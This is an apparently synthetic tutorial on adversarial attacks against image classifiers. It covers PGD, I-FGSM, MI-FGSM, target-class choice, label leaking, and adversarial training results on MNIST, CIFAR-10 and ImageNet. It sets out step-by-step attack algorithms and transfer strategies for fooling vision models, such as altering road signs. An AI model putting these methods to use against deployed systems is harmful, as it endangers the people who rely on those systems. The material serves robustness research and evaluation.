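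Label smoothing is a second possible explanation for I-FGSM's weakness. Kurakin and colleagues define the loss they attack as the cost function used in training. If that included smoothing, the training label might assign 0.90 to the true class. For an image with a true-class probability of 0.95, the derivative for the true logit would then be +0.05, and increasing the loss would raise the probability of the true class. But their paper on printed images gives the loss without smoothing, and I-FGSM did about as badly there. The cause remains unknown, but if a targeted attack leaves lower accuracy than an untargeted one on the same images, the untargeted attack is not working properly.

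### Label leaking

The least-likely attack also does not need the true label, which mattered in 2016 because one-step attacks that use the label can reveal it to the network. This effect explains why the network from the previous section, which was trained on FGSM images, classified FGSM images better than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking and defined it for single images. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image built with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image built without it.

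A misclassified image shows how the leak can arise. Suppose the probabilities are (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) and the first class is correct. FGSM pushes the logits along (−0.70, 0.65, 0.05), away from the first class. The least-likely step pushes them along (−0.30, −0.65, 0.95), mainly away from the second class, which is the network's wrong prediction. The FGSM perturbation therefore carries information about the correct class that the network's prediction lacked, and by training on thousands of such perturbations, the network can learn to infer the class from them. The least-likely perturbation depends only on the image and the network's prediction for it.

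The experiments support this. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network with the one-step least-likely attack, its accuracy at ε = 8 was 73.4%, a little below its 77.3% on clean images. They also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found that it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to have been noticed. They advised against evaluating a model with one-step attacks that use the true label. Iterative attacks did not leak labels, presumably because their patterns are more varied, so evaluators can safely use the true label in multi-step PGD.

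Training on attacks that don't use the true label does not make a network robust, though. The ImageNet networks trained on one-step least-likely images kept 73.9% accuracy under that same attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% under the iterative version. On CIFAR-10, the least-likely target did not even prevent suspiciously high accuracy under FGSM. Wang and Zhang trained a network on one-step least-likely images at ε = 8/255 and measured 92.6% accuracy on clean images, 97.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under a seven-step attack. Starting each training attack from a random point helped more here than the choice of target. It lowered FGSM accuracy to a believable 46.6% and raised accuracy under the seven-step attack to 34.1%.

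### Counting any error or only target hits

An evaluator can score a targeted attack by its error rate, which counts every wrong label, or by its target success rate, which counts only the label t. The two rates differ by the share of images classified as neither the true class nor t. The accuracies in the 2016 table treat any wrong label as an error, so the 0.7% figure does not measure how often the network predicted the least-likely class.

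When Cornelius and colleagues re-evaluated SHIELD, they found a large gap between how often the attack caused a wrong label and how often it produced the target label. This 2018 defence compresses images with JPEG at randomly varying quality, then takes a majority vote of several networks. Neither operation has a usable gradient, so the researchers replaced the compression with a smooth approximation and the vote with an average of the networks' logits. They then ran least-likely PGD for 20 iterations at ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The defence misclassified 983 of them, but gave only 643 the least-likely label.

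They report the attack's success rate as 64.3%. A reader who takes the remaining 35.7% as the defence's robustness overestimates it by a factor of about twenty, because the defence's accuracy was 63.3% without an attack and only 1.7% under attack. The criterion also affects comparisons between defences. When they trained the networks in the ensemble from scratch, the target success rate fell to 48.9%, which they present as a gain in robustness. The new ensemble did make it harder for an attacker to force a chosen class, but accuracy under attack rose only to 2.2%, or five more images in a thousand.

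Cornelius and colleagues also considered a weaker attacker, who knew how the defence worked but had to build the images on substitute networks. The target success rate was then 0%, but accuracy still fell to 21.4% in the most damaging case. Targeted images built on one model rarely make another model predict the target class, so a target success rate of zero is weak evidence for a defence.

One-step attacks almost never produce a chosen label, even with full access to the model. Dong and colleagues ran targeted attacks on groups of six networks with a budget of 48 levels. FGSM produced the target label in at most 0.5% of cases, and I-FGSM in at least 99.6%. The one-step least-likely attack in the ImageNet table cut accuracy from 78% to about 30%. The set-ups differ, but most of the resulting errors were probably labels other than the target.

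The right measure of success depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to admit them as a particular employee needs it to output that employee's label. Any wrong label counts against robust accuracy, so a paper that uses a targeted attack to measure robust accuracy should report the classifier's remaining accuracy under the attack.

### Least-likely, random or most confusing

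Cornelius and colleagues chose the least-likely class because it should be the hardest to reach, so an attacker who can reach it can reach the others more easily. By that reasoning, a successful attack is impressive, but an evaluator learns little from a failed one, since an easier target might have worked.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target class matters on MNIST. Across 1,000 images, the smallest ℓ2 change that their attack found with its best-performing loss averaged 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. With no limit on the distance, the attack always succeeded for all three. Under a fixed budget of 3, however, it would succeed on a typical image for the easiest target and fail for the hardest, so the network's apparent robustness would depend on which target the evaluator chose.

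This difference is large on adversarially trained models. Wang and Zhang compared one-step attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a different kind of one-step adversarial image. One of the attacks targeted the "most confusing" class, meaning the wrong class with the highest probability.

| Images used in training (random start) | FGSM | Most confusing | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
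| FGSM | 55.8% | 55.4% | 75.5% |
| Least likely | 46.6% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Most confusing | 62.6% | 63.9% | 80.1% |

The figures are accuracies under attack, so any wrong prediction counts as an error, whether or not it is the target class. Aiming at the most confusing class was about as strong as FGSM, while aiming at the least-likely class left accuracy 16 to 27 points higher. Wang and Zhang suggest that a small change can rarely move an image into a class that looks very different.

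This is the opposite of the 2016 ImageNet result, probably because the models were trained differently. An undefended network can be pushed to almost any label with a small budget, so a distant target puts the attacker at no disadvantage, and the outcome depends on how well the optimisation runs. Adversarial training makes every label harder to reach, so the outcome depends on the budget instead, and an attack aimed at a distant class may use all of it without changing the label. The least-likely attack was therefore a very strong test of the models of 2016, but it is a weak test of most models now considered robust.

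Random targets have the same weakness. Wang and Zhang report figures for an ImageNet ResNet-152 that another group had trained on PGD images with random targets. Under 100-iteration attacks at ε = 16, its accuracy was 41.7% with random targets and 7.3% with no target. Their own ResNet-152 scored 26.6% and 7.4%, so the first network's lead disappeared under the stronger, untargeted attack. They suspect that the first network did well against random targets partly because it had been trained on the same kind of attack.

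In adversarial training, by contrast, a random target is no worse than the least-likely one. Kurakin and colleagues trained one ImageNet network with each and tested both with FGSM. The two networks' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at every budget, with 76.5% and 76.2% at ε = 8.

Probability is also only a rough guide to how hard a target is. AutoAttack's targeted part tries the nine wrong classes that the network ranks highest. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examines ImageNet pictures on which AutoAttack failed, and for two of them it reports a target class that worked, ranked 18th for one picture and 52nd for the other. The least-likely class may likewise not be the hardest target, because hundreds of ImageNet classes have probabilities close to zero and tiny differences decide which one comes last.

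Some classes are hard to reach whatever the starting image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacks CIFAR-100 networks without access to their weights, and on one ResNet its success rate was 95.3% for "bicycle", 65.3% for "cup" and 14.6% for "road". The paper attributes this to networks recognising some classes by colour or other coarse features that a small perturbation cannot easily imitate. The starting image also matters. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an aeroplane, and that results fluctuate with random targets. If an evaluator tries only one target per image, however they pick it, the result depends on the difficulty of that target as well as the model's robustness. One remedy is to attack every wrong class in turn, as *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019)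 does with its MultiTargeted attack.

Real attackers may not fit any of these schemes. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who wants to make self-driving cars brake suddenly by altering speed-limit signs. For a 60 km/h sign, any of five wrong labels would work: three signs that order an immediate stop, and limits of 20 or 30. An untargeted attack might cause the sign to be misread as a limit of 80, which does not help this attacker. A least-likely attack would aim for the label the network rates least probable, which may be just as useless. The paper introduces loss functions that accept any label from a chosen group. With the same amount of computation, attacks using these functions found working images up to 15 times as often as attacks that picked one acceptable target at random.

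## PGD as the reference white-box attack, 2017

On ImageNet in 2016, I-FGSM missed adversarial inputs for at least a quarter of the images, which was known only because a second attack found them. An evaluator who runs only one attack can't check for misses this way. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues defined the problem that a perfect attacker would solve and studied how close PGD comes to solving it.

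### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each clean image with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation ball:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, E is the average over images and their labels, and L now takes the weights as an argument because training changes them. Suppose two clean images have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and the worst allowed changes raise these to 0.3 and 2.1. Ordinary training minimizes the average clean loss, which is 0.15 here, while the min-max objective is 1.2, most of it from the second image.

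The attack is the inner maximisation, and training a robust model is the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues trace the long history of such formulas in robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald. For neural networks, the formula put attacks and defences into one framework. FGSM solves the inner problem approximately in one step, and I-FGSM does so in several.

If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed change can alter the predicted label. Finding this maximum is difficult. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three approaches: exact combinatorial search, convex relaxations that give an upper bound on the worst loss, and local search with gradients, which gives only a lower bound. PGD is a local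 search, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee that the label will stay the same throughout the ball.

### The algorithm

For an image x with true label y, untargeted PGD runs as follows:

1. Pick a random point x₀ in the perturbation ball and clip it to the legal pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient g = ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) at the current image.
3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball around x, and clip it to the legal pixel range.
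5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps.
6. For each restart, go back to step 1 with a new random point.

The step depends on the norm:

ℓ∞: xₖ + α · sign(g)

ℓ2: xₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

The ℓ∞ version moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly α, while the ℓ2 version moves the whole image a distance α along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues chose the gradient's sign because it makes the step size easier to set. With the raw gradient, the distance moved would depend on the gradient's length, which can differ by many orders of magnitude between images.

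For the ℓ∞ ball, the random start adds an independent uniform draw between −ε and ε to each pixel value. A uniform draw from an ℓ2 ball needs a random direction and a random length, and in high dimensions the length is almost always close to ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, about 95% of draws have a length within 0.1% of ε.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly in every run. The version in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* also checks the label after each step, so the attack can stop at the first misclassification. Without early stopping, 20 runs of 100 steps take 2,000 backward passes per image.

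### Three steps on two pixels

This example uses an image with two pixels, 0.50 and 0.30, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.04. The attack starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple, and the gradient signs are invented.

| Step | Gradient signs | Total change before projection | Total change after projection | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.54, 0.26) |
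| 2 | (+, +) | (0.08, 0.00) | (0.08, 0.00) | (0.58, 0.30) |
| 3 | (+, +) | (0.12, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.04) | (0.60, 0.34) |

Projection has no effect until the third step, when the first pixel would leave the ball and the attack cuts its change back to 0.10. The second pixel's value first decreases, then increases when its gradient changes sign, a reversal FGSM could not have made.

With a random start, projection can take effect sooner. If the attack began at a change of (0.07, −0.05) and the first gradient had the same signs, one step would give (0.11, −0.09), which projection would reduce to (0.10, −0.09). Clipping can also take effect before projection. If the first pixel's clean value were 0.95, its second step would reach 1.03, so clipping would hold it at 1.00, and its change could never exceed 0.05.

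In the ℓ2 version, suppose the normalised gradient is (0.6, −0.8) at all three steps. Starting from the original image, the total change after three steps is (0.072, −0.096), which has length 0.12. Projection shrinks both entries by the same factor, giving (0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.10.

### How PGD differs from I-FGSM

PGD and I-FGSM use the same ℓ∞ update, since the clipping in I-FGSM is an ℓ∞ projection. The main difference is that PGD starts at a random point instead of the clean image, so restarts can give different results, while repeated runs of I-FGSM give the same one.

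Suppose a pixel can move 8 levels either way. The loss has a peak of 0.5 three levels up and another of 0.9 six levels down, with a dip between them at two levels down. At the clean value, the loss rises as the pixel value increases, so I-FGSM with small steps always ends at 0.5. A random start has a 6/16 chance of landing below the dip, and from there the attack climbs to 0.9. The chance that ten random starts all miss the higher peak is 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.9%.

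PGD also differs in smaller ways from the 2016 version of I-FGSM, which fixed the step size at one brightness level and derived the number of steps from ε. PGD lets the attacker choose both, and it works with any norm for which the attacker can compute the projection. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless describe the repeated FGSM of 2016 as essentially PGD, and their published code lets users switch off the random start. Two papers that report "PGD" with the same budget and number of steps may therefore have used different starting points.

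The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where problems are conventionally stated as minimisation. PGD maximises the loss L by descending on −L. In the lecture notes *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2024) calls the name incorrect and describes the method as gradient ascent. Cevher also distinguishes ascent with the true gradient from the repeated sign steps that practitioners prefer, so "gradient" is imprecise too. "Descent" is correct for PGD_LL, which lowers the loss for its target class.

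### Many maxima with similar losses

The inner problem appears intractable because the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the ball, and a gradient method stops at whichever one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues therefore examined the maxima that PGD finds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for normally trained networks and for networks trained on PGD images.

The first experiment ran PGD 20 times on each example, from uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball, and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose similarly in each run and soon levelled off. Runs on the same example ended at similar losses, especially on CIFAR-10. The second experiment ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five examples from the two test sets, continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained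 networks.

The runs ended at different images, about as far apart as one would expect for two random points in the ball. For an MNIST image with ε = 0.3, that is an ℓ2 distance of roughly 6.9, ignoring pixel clipping. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the successful perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM could not have found them.

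If the many local maxima of the loss are far apart but about equally high, it matters little which one an attack reaches. This is why PGD was treated as a nearly complete solution to the inner maximization problem.

### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a network that is robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks. They considered the restriction to these attacks reasonable because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods. They compared it with cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing time.

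Madry et al. acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would struggle to find them. Even 100,000 random restarts could miss such maxima. If one starting point in a million leads to one, the chance that all 100,000 restarts miss it is about 90%.

The study also compared PGD only with itself. If a network's gradients mislead every run in the same way, the final losses will again cluster tightly, but far below the true maximum. Starting from random pixel values also need not produce very different network outputs. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) measured how far apart the logits of different starts were on a robust CIFAR-10 model. The average distance was 0.38 for uniform random starts and 0.43 after ordinary PGD steps. It rose to 6.41 when two gradient steps were used to push the logits in random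 directions.

Restarts can help even when all runs reach similar losses, as the MNIST results show. Two maxima with almost the same loss can fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so one run may fail where another succeeds.

Proofs cover much simpler cases. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that the inner PGD attack converges for two-layer networks, but their proof requires a modified loss. For the deep networks people evaluate, the support for the conjecture is experimental.

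### The 2017 results

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits and 6.4% of digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues then trained the same architecture on PGD images made with 40 steps of size 0.01. The table gives the resulting network's accuracy under attack. The transfer columns use adversarial images generated using an independently trained copy of the network and a different architecture.

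| Attack on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | White-box | Transfer from copy | Transfer from other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | | |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | | |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 95.7% | |
| Targeted, 40 steps | 92.7% | | |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% | 97.0% | |
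| Same loss, high-confidence setting | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The last two rows also use PGD, but with a loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 89.3%, which raised the share of misclassified images to 10.7%, from 6.8% with one 40-step run. None of the single-run attacks came close to reducing accuracy that far.

Part of the reason is that 40 steps of 0.01 are too few to explore the whole ball. A pixel that starts at one edge needs 60 steps to travel the 0.6 to the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used steps of 2ε/40 when it retrained the network at several budgets, which makes 40 steps just enough. Still, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered accuracy more than one run with 100 steps, though they took eight times the computation.

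The targeted attack reduced accuracy to 92.7%, half a point lower than untargeted PGD with the same number of steps. The single untargeted run must therefore have missed adversarial inputs for at least 50 of the 10,000 test images. FGSM images from the other architecture were slightly more effective than white-box FGSM, though much weaker than white-box PGD.

On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained on PGD images with seven steps of two brightness levels gave these accuracies:

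| Attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels | White-box | Transfer from copy | Transfer from copy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | | |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | | |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | |

The training attack takes seven steps of two levels each, 14 levels in total, so it falls one step short of crossing the ball, which is 16 levels wide. Using 20 steps lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points, and other settings made no significant further difference. Images built on an undefended copy of the network lowered accuracy by less than two points.

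Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but far from satisfactory. They were more confident about MNIST, where the network classified at least 89% of the images correctly under every attack they tried.

One result in the paper's appendix is evidence against the idea that PGD nearly solves the inner problem. On the wide CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 4.1% after 7 steps and 3.5% after 20. But 7-step PGD images built on one such network reduced the accuracy of an independently initialised copy to 0.0%, so PGD on the network's own gradients had missed some adversarial inputs. Vanishing gradients on very confident predictions may be the cause, as they may have been for I-FGSM on ImageNet.

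### The public challenges

Mądry's research group invited others to do better in two public contests, MadryLab's *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, using the same budgets as the paper. At first they could see the training code and architecture but not the weights, so they had to rely on transfer.

The best transfer attack on MNIST reduced accuracy to 92.76%. It used AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the changes to the images. PGD against three adversarially trained copies at once reduced accuracy to 93.54%. On CIFAR-10, no one beat the organisers' own entry, which used PGD on a public copy of the network and reduced accuracy to 63.39%.

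In late 2017 the organisers released the weights and opened white-box leaderboards. The table shows how accuracy fell. It includes tuned PGD runs from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, which were not leaderboard entries.

| White-box attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (2017) | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run (2017) | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
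| PGD with restarts (2017–18) | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (2018) | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| Ordinary PGD, tuned (2019) | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted (2019) | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with diversified starts (2020) | 88.13% | 44.00% |

When MadryLab closed the MNIST challenge in May 2022, the strongest attack was Guided Local Attack, which reduced the model's accuracy to 88.00%. The model classified 162 fewer images correctly under this attack than under PGD with 50 restarts in 2017, but only 21 fewer than under tuned PGD. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Tashiro and colleagues reduced accuracy to 44.00%, leaving 121 fewer images correctly classified than PGD with ten restarts and 51 fewer than tuned PGD.

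The conjecture held up well for these two networks. Years of later attacks improved only slightly on PGD, and two of the best, MultiTargeted and PGD with diversified starts, are variants of it. Gradient-free search also did not do much better. The Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, lowered accuracy on MNIST to 88.25%.

But the PGD that supports the conjecture uses far more computation than the PGD in most papers. The tuned MNIST attack used 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or 1.8 million gradients per image, while a single run of the 2017 attack used 40. One 100-step run left 452 more images correctly classified than the final winner did. Good starting points can replace much of the computation. On CIFAR-10, Tashiro and colleagues reduced accuracy to 44.45% with 400 gradients per image, slightly lower than tuned PGD did with 180,000.

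The structure of the MNIST network's first layer may explain why PGD needed restarts more on that network than on the CIFAR-10 one. Mądry and colleagues found that the layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it did little more than compare each pixel with a few thresholds. A pixel below all the thresholds has a gradient of zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change it. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* confirms that the loss is uneven around MNIST images, whereas adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. Thresholds alone were not enough for robustness, since simple PGD fooled a network on every test image when Mądry and colleagues built similar features into it by hand.

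Thresholding helps against changes within the ℓ∞ limit used in training, but not against all other changes. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also tested changes larger than 0.3, and found conditions in which the network did worse than undefended ones. Mądry and colleagues did report good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with budgets as large as 4.5, at which the changes could confuse even a person. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* more cautiously describes adversarial training as giving good robustness at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. The conjecture does not cover label-only attacks, but measuring robust accuracy requires testing them too. The challenges did not test defences that give PGD misleading gradients, since both networks had trained on PGD images.

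### PGD inside adversarial training

An attack that nearly solves the inner problem is also useful for the outer one. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the altered images. The attack needs no restarts during training because every image gets a new random start on each pass through the data.

The alternatives in 2017 were much worse. The table compares three versions of the wide CIFAR-10 network, which differ only in their training images.

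| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on PGD images lowered clean accuracy by almost eight points and required a larger network. A narrower version reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD, and very small MNIST networks trained this way predicted the same class for every image.

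The theoretical case for the procedure rests on Danskin's theorem. To lower the worst-case loss, the trainer needs its gradient with respect to the weights, and that loss contains a maximisation. The theorem says that if a single change δ* attains the maximum, and the loss is smooth in the weights, one can find δ* first and then differentiate as if it were fixed:

∇θ max L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

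A strong attack thus finds the input at which to compute an ordinary training gradient. The theory assumes a smooth network and an exact maximum of the loss, but ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues showed experimentally that training still steadily lowered the loss under attack.

They also claimed that, when several changes to an image attain the maximum loss, any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose two changes tie for the highest loss, and an update based on the first lowers its loss by 0.1 but raises the loss of the second by 0.2. The worst-case loss has then risen by 0.2. The 2017 proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss,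 and assumed that moving the opposite way lowers it. When several changes tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial input per image.

The error did little to displace PGD training. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) described it as the most successful defence of its time, and *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) still treated it as a competitive baseline. Latorre and colleagues called it the gold standard in the paper that refuted the claim. Their corrected method raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values. They report that current theory cannot explain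 why.

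## MI-FGSM and the 2017 competition

Iterative attacks did better than FGSM on the network whose gradients they used, but worse on other networks. Kurakin and colleagues found this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by building adversarial images from 1,000 ImageNet pictures on one Inception v3 network and testing them on others. The table gives results at ε = 16 for two of those other networks, a second Inception v3 trained from different random weights and an Inception v4.

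| Attack built on the first Inception v3 | Error rate, same network | Error rate, second Inception v3 | Error rate, Inception v4 | Transfer rate, second Inception v3 | Transfer rate, Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 42% | 46% | 33% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 32% | 27% | 13% | 9% |

The error rates are computed over all the images, while the transfer rates are computed only over images that the first network classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack. The transfer rate is the share of those images that also fooled the other network. By this measure, attacks that were stronger on the first network transferred worse.

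The transfer rate probably overstates how well FGSM transfers, because FGSM fools the first network mainly on images that are easy to attack, and those images are likely to be easy to attack on other networks too. The error rates of FGSM and I-FGSM on the second Inception v3 are almost equal. The least-likely attack did badly on both measures. It fooled one copy of Inception v3 on practically every image, but raised another copy's error rate only about ten percentage points above the roughly 22% it has on clean images.

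Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit, meaning that many small steps adapt the image to one network's exact weights. They advised attackers without the weights to use a one-step method, and noted that a larger budget helps. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%.

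### The algorithm

Dong and colleagues wanted an attack that would be strong on the surrogate and still transfer. They took I-FGSM and added momentum, a technique from optimisation in which each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. MI-FGSM runs as follows:

1. Set the step size to α = ε/T, the starting image to x₀ = x and the running total to g₀ = 0.
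2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) at the current image.
3. Divide this gradient by its ℓ1 norm and add it to the running total, after multiplying the old total by the decay factor μ.
4. Move each pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the new total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps.

In symbols:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

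MI-FGSM starts from the clean image, without a random start, and takes steps of size ε/T. As in Laugros and colleagues' LL-PGD, this step size makes projection unnecessary, but the attack still has to keep pixels in the legal range.

MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm because gradient size varies a lot between iterations, though Dong and colleagues note that any other norm would work. Without this division, a few large gradients would dominate the total. Wang and Zhang's averages for an undefended CIFAR-10 network suggest that gradients are roughly 18 times as large on misclassified images as on correctly classified ones, so those computed after the label changed would far outweigh those from before.

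Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel is 0.6, then −0.4, then −0.3, and μ = 1:

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves | Running total | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | + | 0.6 | + |
| 2 | −0.4 | − | 0.2 | + |
| 3 | −0.3 | − | −0.1 | − |

I-FGSM reverses at the second step. MI-FGSM reverses only at the third, once the negative gradients outweigh the first positive one. After three steps, I-FGSM has left the pixel one step below its original value and MI-FGSM has left it one step above. (In a real image the entries would be far smaller, because their absolute values add up to 1 over all the pixels, but the attack uses only the sign of the total.)

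The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. With μ = 0.5, the totals in the example would be 0.6, −0.1 and −0.35, which gives the same moves as I-FGSM. With μ = 2, they would be 0.6, 0.8 and 1.3, so the pixel would move up three times and end where FGSM would have put it. A factor above 1 gives old gradients more weight than new ones, and the attack starts to resemble FGSM split into smaller steps.

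Other versions need only small changes. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the total itself, scaled to length α:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

The targeted form of MI-FGSM accumulates the gradient of the loss for the target label and, like PGD_LL, subtracts the step. The same method adds momentum to any iterative gradient attack.

### Transfer from a single surrogate

Dong and colleagues measured transfer between their seven networks on the 1,000 correctly classified images from their white-box tests. They tested every attack on the same images, which avoids the selection problem in the 2016 transfer rates. They used ε = 16, ten iterations and μ = 1. The table gives untargeted success rates for images built on Inception v3. The last column covers three networks with ensemble adversarial training, a defence that trains a network partly on adversarial images built on other networks.

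| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Three defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8–11.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1–7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8–15.2% |

I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM here too, so the 2016 result was not just an effect of how Kurakin and colleagues selected images. Using each of the four undefended networks as the surrogate in turn gives twelve pairs of undefended surrogate and target, and I-FGSM beat FGSM in only two of them. MI-FGSM beat both attacks in all twelve pairs, and in ten its success rate was more than double I-FGSM's. Its success rate on the defended networks never exceeded 26.1%.

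The ℓ2 results follow a similar pattern. When transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step, iterative and momentum attacks succeeded on 41.0%, 39.9% and 67.6% of images. These rates are higher than the ℓ∞ ones mainly because the budget is larger. Dong and colleagues set it at 16√N for an image with N pixel values, which is the ℓ2 norm of a change of 16 levels in every value, so the ℓ2 budget allows every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows and many others.

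They also varied one setting at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate:

- As μ rose from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success on the other networks rose to a single peak at about μ = 1 and then fell.
- As the number of iterations rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's transfer gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Both attacks are identical to FGSM at one iteration, so on Inception v4 the first fell from 28.2% to 22.8% and the second climbed to 48.8%.
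- As ε rose from 1 to 40 with steps of one level, success on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to ε for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker with momentum can therefore reach a given success rate with a less visible change.

The sweep over iterations stopped at ten. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, ran both attacks for longer, crafting examples on a ResNet-50 and testing them on Inception v3 at ε = 16/255. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% after two iterations and fell to 15.5% by twenty, and MI-FGSM's also declined. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, found that extra iterations helped most of the transfer attacks it compared, but not always. An attacker who cannot see the target's outputs cannot know in advance when to stop.

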